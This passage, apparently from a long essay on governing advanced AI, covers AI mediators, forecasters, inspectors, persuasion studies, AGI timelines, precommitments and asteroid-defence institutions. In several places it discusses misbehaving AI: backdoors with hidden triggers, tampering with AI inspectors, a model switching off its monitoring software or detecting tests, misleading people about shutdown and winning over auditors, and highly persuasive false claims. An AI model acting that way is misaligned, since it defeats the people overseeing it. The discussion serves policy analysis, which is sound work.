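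Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average, as it would in a change from 60–40 to 64–36. In another 75 groups, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement did not rise. So the mediation seems to have mattered, but it may not have mattered that the mediator was an AI, since views converged in a similar way when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

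People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the machine's first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so the machine didn't simply side with the majority. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

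All these people could agree without giving anything up, but a government that agrees to slow its AI programme makes a sacrifice, so it has a reason to misstate its views to a mediator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that a machine that weighed how strongly people feel would reward exaggeration. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which leave less room for exaggeration, but a diplomat could still submit a false ranking. The essay also warns that a model may misread people who don't write in standard English, which would be a serious fault in international negotiations.

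The machine doesn't check facts either. If five people share a false belief about AI, it will give them a clear and agreeable statement of that belief. Tessler and colleagues also accept that people who never meet can't get to know each other. Partly for this reason, the Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the relationships between people in a debate. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may need those relationships more than they need good wording.

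The AI mediator looks more useful inside a country, where officials may want to know what rules on AI the public would accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how American patients, doctors and experts worked out a fairer way to allocate kidneys for transplant. The new system was widely praised but took 20 years. A mediator that drafts statements in seconds could shorten some of that process, though it wouldn't get the result passed into law any faster.

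### Colleagues at Procter & Gamble

AI can also help a group by doing part of the work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing new ideas for their own parts of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, and to work with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing how anyone had worked.

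| | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.37 standard deviations puts a typical person with AI ahead of about 64 per cent of people who worked alone without it. People with AI also finished faster.

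Once someone had the AI, adding a human partner barely changed the average quality of ideas. But about 15 per cent of the ideas from pairs with AI were among the best tenth, compared with 5.8 per cent for people working alone without AI. This is a reason to keep the second person, because a group trying to contain a dangerous machine may need one excellent idea more than many fairly good ones.

Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial specialists tended to suggest commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as more balanced thinking, and it may well be when the task is designing a new razor. But it might be a problem for a safety committee that recruited people from different professions so that they would notice different dangers.

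Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the work. Four of the researchers were company employees, and another had been its paid consultant. These ties are a reason to repeat the study independently. Even a successful replication would be evidence about colleagues who want the same product to do well, not about competing companies.

### Forecasters

A typical AI forecaster breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the news for each, gets estimates from several language models and combines them into a probability. People compare these systems with superforecasters, whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

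AI bots have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on contests between the two at Metaculus, a forecasting website. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The best ten bots, as a team, scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the best ten, scoring −12.08.

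In September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting tournaments for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, calls success in such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict tests. But its writer, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks that AI is close to human performance, having thought otherwise a year earlier.

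The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) makes the most disputed claim, based on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The institute accepts that its comparison gets less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

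Good Judgment also suspects the bots may copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices reflect the odds. ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price for some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August 2026, no entrant with enough results to judge had reliably improved on that price. The two that came closest were a leading AI system and the median superforecaster, so the criticism applies to the humans on this test as well.

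Governments would need harder forecasts than these, such as how the risk of disaster would change if companies slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts expected it to improve gradually. They wouldn't guess how it now compared with the average smart person, but they thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

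A forecast that both rivals trusted might help them cooperate, as Forethought hopes. Suppose two governments each think that losing control of a superintelligence would be 20 times as bad as winning the race would be good. Each then does better to race if the chance of losing control is below about 4.8 per cent, and to hold back if it is higher and the other side also holds back. The forecaster would have to distinguish a 4 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one, and a forecast of 4 per cent would give both governments a reason to speed up.

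Nobody could check such an answer against experience. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance on each of 100 days, we can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, and a bot that forecasts elections accurately may be bad at forecasting it.

People can also use forecasts against their rivals. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen, says that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. He thinks the technology can do good but worries that "maybe Russia or China has better systems". A government that could foresee a rival's next move might use that ability to win the race rather than end it.

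### Negotiators and inspectors

Many negotiations go wrong because each side conceals what it would accept. Say you would sell your house for as little as £300,000 and I would pay up to £320,000, but we both bluff and the sale falls through. We could each tell an AI our true limit in confidence, and it could propose a price without revealing either limit. In negotiations with many parties and issues, it could also search through far more possible deals than diplomats can.

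But if I expect the AI to split the difference, I'll tell it that my limit is £305,000. Confidentiality makes it safer to tell a mediator the truth, but I may still get a better deal by lying. Likewise, a government that would accept a strict limit on AI training might claim that it could accept only a loose one.

Inspection may be the more valuable use of AI. METR had to leave out most of its most informative evidence about Anthropic because publishing it might have helped competitors. An AI inspector could read everything in a company's data centre, report only whether the company had broken the agreed limit, and delete what it had read. Forethought suggests using AI as arms inspectors in roughly this way. If this worked, rivals could check each other without revealing their secrets.

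Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a model behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and a government might suspect that its rival had planted one. Forethought describes what these tools might do but reports no tests of them. The best evidence on AI and group judgement therefore comes from people with little reason to cheat, and there is hardly any on inspection, the use that would matter most between rivals.

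Forethought also warns that better coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power. It adds that tools for making unbreakable commitments could help people extort concessions through credible threats, or could bind humanity to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

### Persuasion

An AI that can help people reach an agreement may also be able to steer them towards the one its owner wants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured AI's ability to persuade in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

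The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive.

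The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to human speed and length, at which point it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were poor at noticing the false ones.

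In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. A minister with experienced staff might be harder to persuade, but one who consulted the same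 AI adviser every morning would give it many more chances to do so.

Tessler and colleagues looked for this danger in the Habermas Machine and found no evidence that groups in the citizens' assembly changed their minds because the machine's statements leaned one way. But they had designed it to write statements that people would endorse, and somebody else could train a similar machine to lead people towards a chosen answer. An institution could reduce the risk by limiting how much an AI adviser may write, having people check its claims, and asking a second adviser to argue the other side. The institution would lose some of the benefit, because the large amount of information that makes AI persuasive is also part of what makes it useful.

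### Shared faults and growing reliance

AI tools might share the faults they are supposed to guard against. An unreliable AI could forecast many elections honestly and then mislead people about whether to shut it down. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that a misaligned AI could win over its auditors.

One reply is that some of these tools can be fairly weak. The Habermas Machine used a specially trained version of Chinchilla, a small and already dated model. The researchers found evidence that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions. An AI mediator may therefore never need to be powerful enough to be dangerous. But much of the recent improvement in forecasting has come from bigger models, and the most accurate forecaster may also be the one people understand least.

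People can also check some tools more easily than others. They can vote down a statement they dislike and compare a forecast with what happens. But if an AI inspector reports that a secret laboratory is following the rules, people may have no other way to check whether that is true. Using models from several companies would help, if the models don't all make the same mistake or collude.

A slower danger is that people stop doing the work themselves. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, these institutions will have less reason to act on what people want. Each replacement may save money and seem sensible, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. By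 the time people object, they may have too little influence left to reverse the change.

The tools in this section could contribute to that. A manager who read the Procter & Gamble results might give each employee an AI instead of a human partner. The Habermas Machine already predicts how each person would vote before the vote takes place, and a busy official might one day skip the vote itself. ForecastBench went two years without new forecasts from its superforecasters while its AI entrants kept improving. If people stop making their own forecasts, they will have nothing to compare the AI's forecasts with.

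Institutions could resist this by requiring a human vote on every statement and having staff make some forecasts unaided, as airline pilots still practise flying by hand. Such rules take time and money, so a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't, which makes protecting human judgement another collective action problem.

### When the conflict is real

Better information helps people who fail to cooperate because they are uncertain. If a forecaster had told Barrett and Dannenberg's players the threshold to within a few chips, some of their groups would probably have avoided the catastrophe. But the players who faced a wide range of possible thresholds already knew the odds exactly, and an adviser could only have confirmed that buying another chip wasn't worth the money.

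Information can even make a conflict worse. If a forecasting tool showed that a race was close, both sides might cut their precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

AI tools have most to offer rival governments that would each hold back from racing if they were sure the other would too. An AI inspector that both trusted could prevent a race between them. Each government's engineers would first have to examine how the inspector works and try to deceive it, to find its faults before either side relied on it to decide whether to race.

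## What preparing in advance requires

Rival governments would need years to build an AI inspector they both trusted, so they would have to start before they knew whether they needed one. Premise 4 is that people can organise before the danger is clear. But early planners don't know exactly what they are planning for, and most people hesitate to act on a danger that others still doubt.

### The Collingridge dilemma

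In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known statement of the problem, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

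In 1900 a city council could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but nobody had seen what thousands of cars do to a city. Today's councillors know about jams and smog, but restricting cars is harder because people have chosen their homes and jobs assuming they can drive. Similarly, a hospital that has dismissed its clerks and given their work to an AI can't simply switch the AI off if it turns out to be unreliable.

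In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson accepts that the dilemma is real but thinks it is often less severe in practice. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand. People may also have good control over a risk they know little about. Nuclear power stations are few and run by technically competent organisations, so engineers could build in several layers of safety without being able to predict every accident.

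Parson finds three kinds of risk harder to manage. Some work through a mechanism that scientists have only recently identified, as when they discovered that chemicals already in wide use were destroying the ozone layer. Some depend mostly on how people respond to the technology. Others, including AI, come from technologies so loosely defined that people argue about the name. But frontier AI also resembles nuclear power, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. Governments therefore have better control over AI than their poor knowledge of it suggests, though they will lose some of that control if training becomes cheap.

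Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma but neglect what Collingridge recommended. He advised making mistakes easy to correct, which doesn't require predicting the future. He recommended keeping alternatives available, preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, and avoiding decisions that can't be taken in small steps. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". A temporary limit on an AI model has a low control cost because a regulator can lift it next month, while building a superintelligence that might escape control could have an infinite one.

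### Why there may be no fire alarm

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will never be a moment when AI is obviously close to being dangerous, though many people expect to wait for one before acting. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time.

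In Yudkowsky's view, the students worried more about looking foolish than about the fire. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to walk out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that there would be many signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but none that everyone would accept as a warning, because people can explain away any success. When the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, they could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, rather than that AGI was closer. Experts may also fail to see a breakthrough coming, even when it is their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and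 they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. Yudkowsky imagined that even shortly before AGI arrived, respectable people would hardly dare to say it was ten years away. But in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a magazine profile accompanying an innovation award that AGI was two or three years away. So a prominent person can now say that AGI is near without losing his reputation.

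Agreement about what to do is still missing. The attack on Hugging Face in July didn't produce it, and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September got a mixed response from leaders. The public may have felt differently, but leaders seem to be watching each other for cues much more than acting together.

The attack was a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger and may move people to act. A government can respond to one without deciding when AGI will arrive. If an AI breaks into another company's computers, for example, it is reasonable to require stronger barriers around such systems whether AGI is two years away or 20. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a stronger objection to plans that wait for proof that AGI is near than to plans that respond to particular failures.

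One reader of his essay suggested that governments and companies could instead choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what they will do when they see it. This suggestion assumes that people leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because they have practised doing so since childhood.

### When experts expect AGI

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030 or sooner. By October his estimate was 2028 or 2029.

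The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also brought its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They changed their forecast largely because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

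Lee (2026) compares two AGI predictions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether such predictions can be marked right or wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it, so people may still be arguing in 2028 about whether he was right. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, set a demanding definition before forecasting, and its median expert expects AGI in 2050. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc.

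| Who | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027 |
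| Legg | November 2026 | AGI, with no definition reported | 65% chance before 2028 |

Some of these forecasts could be right at the same time. AI might replace the researchers at one company in 2027 and still be too expensive or unreliable for most office work many years later. Planners should therefore ask which dangers each ability would create. An AI that can improve other AIs may become hard to control long before it can do every desk job cheaply, so an inspectorate due to be ready by 2050 could be far too late.

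The wording of a question also affects the answer. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, gave 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, and may have chosen a later date for all jobs to be consistent with those answers.

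Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But people who correctly predicted 18 months of steady improvement may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, particularly if the last few abilities are the hardest to develop.

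Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law and then hire and train inspectors. The government should have begun in 2024 if AGI arrives in 2028, but it can wait until 2046 if AGI arrives in 2050. In the second case, inspectors it hires now may retire without using their training. A median forecast isn't enough to decide when to begin, because an expert whose median is 2050 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI before 2030.

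### What can wait for better AI

Planners can't prepare for everything, and some work will be much easier once better AI is available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, offers a test for what to put off. A task can wait if a later AI could do it much better and the delay would cause little harm, but not if the problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it, or if the chance to solve it will pass before that AI exists.

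Searching for new medicines without AI is an example of work that might wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery far faster, extra money spent on existing methods helps only until then, because AI will go on to find far more drugs than that money did. This argument applies to extra spending on existing methods, not to treating today's patients.

Preventing a small group from using AI to seize a country can't wait until a superintelligence is available to help, because the group might succeed earlier with a moderately capable AI. Once in power, they would also control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to remove them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI would surely find it easier to take over with help from people who already had some power.

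The test assumes that the later AI will be on our side. If nobody yet knows whether an AI has human morality, it would be foolish to postpone that question until the AI can answer it. Developing ways to check AI and switch it off is therefore one of the tasks that can't wait.

Laws and appointments also take time that AI can't save. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American officials met to consider authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A legislature could have agreed on an emergency exception to that notice period years earlier.

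An agreement to share power may be possible only early, because each side will more readily accept limits on the winner while it fears losing. Later, a superintelligence could draft the perfect treaty, but the country that owned it might see no reason to sign.

### The case against anticipation

Anticipatory governance means building the ability to steer a technology before its effects are known or fixed. Its critics object, first, that it ignores how people adapt technologies to purposes their inventors never imagined. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes this objection seriously in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He recalls predictions that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers and that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets. Later research found that echo chambers were more complicated than predicted and that targeted advertising had modest effects,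 if any.

Lazar nevertheless defends thinking ahead, provided that people limit themselves to asking what dangers and opportunities would follow if plausible successors to today's AI entered today's institutions. For example, AI agents that shop and book travel for people might give even more power to the large companies that own the online platforms. Identifying this possibility shows designers and regulators something they could change, and it doesn't require predicting that the companies will rule the world.

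Lazar's best example is discrimination. Researchers showed early on that carelessly designed software for making decisions about people would disadvantage minorities, and he credits them with keeping the harm smaller than many had feared. A sceptic could say that the fears were exaggerated. The same can be said whenever prevention succeeds, so it is hard to learn from experience whether anticipation works.

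Lazar's method also assumes, as he acknowledges, that transformative AI will resemble today's systems and that the rest of the world will look much as it does now when that AI arrives. He thinks both assumptions are reasonable but accepts that experts disagree. The further a plan departs from these assumptions, the stronger the critics' first objection becomes.

A second objection is that early rules may be the wrong ones. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The newspaper contrasts this with another report, in which he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. The two views are compatible if he wants higher standards without detailed rules, but somebody would still have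 to set those standards.

Wrong rules can last a long time. Genus and Stirling note that the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Rules can also fail to prevent what they were meant to prevent. Parson notes that researchers easily got round legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

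A fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model could fail in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If this continued, a model that needed 900 units of computation when the limit became law would need only 100 units two years later. A developer could then stay under the limit and still train a model as capable as one the law had originally blocked.

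In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to building policy around speculative scenarios about superintelligence. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They think governments should instead become more resilient to many kinds of shock. Reporting incidents, protecting whistle-blowers and hiring technical experts would be useful in many possible futures. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and could leave everyone exposed if those few failed.

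Lazar replies that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies, since a software update can deliver a new model to an enormous number of people. But a hospital takes longer to reorganise around a new model than to receive it, so Lazar may be right that AI reaches people quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that it changes their work slowly. An AI could attack computer networks before hospitals had reorganised around it.

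Both sides could support measures that impose little burden and are useful in many futures. They disagree about burdensome restrictions whose value depends on superintelligence being near and dangerous. Resilience is not enough if the first serious failure might not be survivable, so anyone who rejects restrictions altogether needs to be confident that it will be. If it is survivable, those who demand restrictions now still need to show that the benefits justify the burden.

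### Plans for more than one future

A planner who can't tell which forecast is right can look for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them. Suppose a government is considering three plans, with the following invented total costs in billions of dollars.

| | Dangerous AI arrives in 2028 | Dangerous AI arrives in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a clear sign | 100 | 0 | 90 |
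| Train a small team and pass emergency powers | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| License every developer now | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Regret is the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan for that future would have cost. Waiting is the best plan if the danger is far off, but a terrible one if it is near. The small team is never the best plan, but its regret is never more than 20 billion. But if the team did so badly in 2028 that it cost more than 50 billion, licensing would have the smaller maximum regret. The method still requires judging how bad a disaster would be, but not predicting the year the danger will arrive.

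Governments can also make precommitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated trigger is met. Optimists and pessimists can sign the same precommitment, because optimists expect that the trigger will never be met and they will never have to act. Precommitments could also help with threshold uncertainty (not knowing where the danger begins), because people can agree on an exact trigger even if the danger actually begins at a different point.

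The optimist may try to get out of the promise once the trigger has been met and keeping it has become a burden. Barrett and Dannenberg's players often broke pledges that nobody could enforce. A precommitment therefore needs a penalty for breaking it, and someone other than the person who made it must judge whether the trigger has been met.

One way to prepare in advance is to create dormant powers, for example by passing a law that lets a regulator stop an AI system only after a specified event. The legislature can debate such a law calmly, instead of writing it in the week after a disaster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Lazar similarly proposes that philosophers prepare something like standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at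 short notice.

Governments might abuse emergency powers over AI, for instance by declaring an emergency in order to shut down a company they dislike. A court should be able to review each use of these powers, and each use should end after a fixed time. Officials also need to practise using them, because a regulator who has never ordered a shutdown may spend the first day of an emergency finding out whom to contact.

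Legislatures usually guard against fixing the wrong rules with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. If the limit on computing power had expired after two years, legislators would have had to notice that it no longer worked. But a sunset clause can let a good law expire because legislators are busy or companies lobby them to do nothing. When losing a protection would be dangerous, it is safer to require a review and keep the law in force until the legislature votes to change it.

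Parson wants controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He accepts that this would move some authority from elected legislators to technical experts and raise questions about accountability. A legislature could keep the most important decisions for itself, such as whether a regulator may ever stop a system, and leave experts to revise the tests.

### What a false alarm costs

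Suppose a law contains this precommitment:

- **Trigger:** in a test run by independent inspectors, a model tries to switch off the software that monitors it.
- **Action:** the developer stops running the model outside a sealed laboratory for 30 days.
- **Decision:** the inspectors decide whether the trigger has been met, and the developer may appeal only after it has stopped.
- **End:** the developer may restart after 30 days unless a court extends the pause.

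Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is the cost of pausing a harmless model. Let *M* be the cost of a missed alarm, which is the harm that a pause would have prevented, minus the cost of that pause. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, pausing is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If pausing a safe model costs $2 billion and failing to pause a dangerous one costs $198 billion, the inspectors should pause any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if it is probably safe.

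Now suppose that 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and the inspectors can choose between two tests. The sensitive test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also stops 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The strict test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and stops only 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 20 | $3,960 billion |
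| Pause every model | 980 | 0 | $1,960 billion |
| Sensitive test | 98 | 2 | $592 billion |
| Strict test | about 10 | 8 | about $1,604 billion |

The sensitive test costs by far the least, although only 18 of its 116 alarms are real. It would still be the right policy even though newspapers would report many unnecessary pauses. But if a missed alarm cost only $18 billion, the strict test would cost less, at about $164 billion against $232 billion for the sensitive test. The sensitive test is worth its extra false alarms only if a missed alarm costs more than about 15 times as much as a false one. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be will therefore disagree about the trigger, even if they accept the same test results.

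False alarms do more harm if they lead developers to stop obeying the test. Suppose developers always obey the strict test but ignore some of the sensitive test's alarms, both real and false. The sensitive test remains cheaper than the strict one only if developers obey it at least 70 per cent of the time. If they obey it half the time, 11 dangerous models go unpaused and the total cost rises to about $2,276 billion, which is more than the cost of pausing every model.

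A less disruptive first response would make false alarms easier to tolerate. The developer might disconnect the model from the internet for three days while inspectors looked for the cause, and begin the 30-day pause only if they found something worrying. This would keep the cost of control low, as Collingridge wanted. People tolerate fire drills for a similar reason, since they only have to stand in a car park for ten minutes.

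The calculation also assumes that a pause always prevents the harm, that inspectors know how often their tests are wrong, and that a missed alarm does finite harm. If a missed alarm could lead to human extinction, *M* becomes so large that almost any suspicion justifies a pause, and the formula no longer helps inspectors choose between models. A model could also pass the test because it detected that it was being tested. For an AI that might do irreversible harm the first time it escaped control, the decision would have to come before anyone had built a model to test.

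## Institutions that were set up before a disaster

People have organised against other dangers before the worst happened, so there is some historical evidence on premises 4 and 5. Astronomers prepared for asteroids, health officials for pandemics, and governments for damage to the ozone layer and a nuclear arms race. For each case, we can ask what people knew beforehand, who paid, what powers the institution had and what happened when it was tested. These four cases are not a fair sample, because they are famous and few people remember institutions that prepared for something that never happened.

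### Asteroids

An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and smaller ones still reach Earth. In February 2013 a rock about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the explosion had the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people.

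Later that year the UN's committee on outer space endorsed plans for two bodies, which a working group had been discussing for over a decade. Astronomers in the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) look for dangerous objects and calculate their paths. Space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consider how to deflect the objects.

American taxpayers have paid for much of the search. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The programme's budget rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, but NASA still missed the deadline. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that the astronomer Amy Mainzer told Congress this was because the telescopes weren't sensitive enough. A new space telescope should meet the goal within 10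 to 12 years. The work will therefore finish many years late, even though the danger is widely accepted and the cost is tiny for the United States.

Neither body can order anyone to do anything. The Outer Space Institute describes SMPAG as an advisory group outside the UN whose members make non-binding decisions by consensus. The institute thinks this informality helps agencies cooperate even when their governments are suspicious of each other.

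The two bodies did, however, agree in advance on when to act. IAWN issues a warning if an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. SMPAG starts work at the same probability if the object is more than 50 metres wide. These precommitments cover only warnings and advice.

The two bodies faced a test in December 2024, when a telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4. IAWN's alert of 29 January, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3 per cent chance of an impact, based on calculations by centres in the United States and Europe. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres wide and could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. Kofler writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the UN's space office then notified every member state, for the first time since the General Assembly welcomed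 the two bodies in 2015.

The chance of an impact rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 per cent and closed the alert.

The estimated risk rose before it fell because of how astronomers narrow down an asteroid's path. At first they know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a strip that includes the Earth. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and every position on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. More observations might shorten the strip to 33 Earth-widths with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to about 3 per cent. A few more nights of observations may then shorten it until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The estimate can rise and fall in this way without the astronomers having made a mistake.

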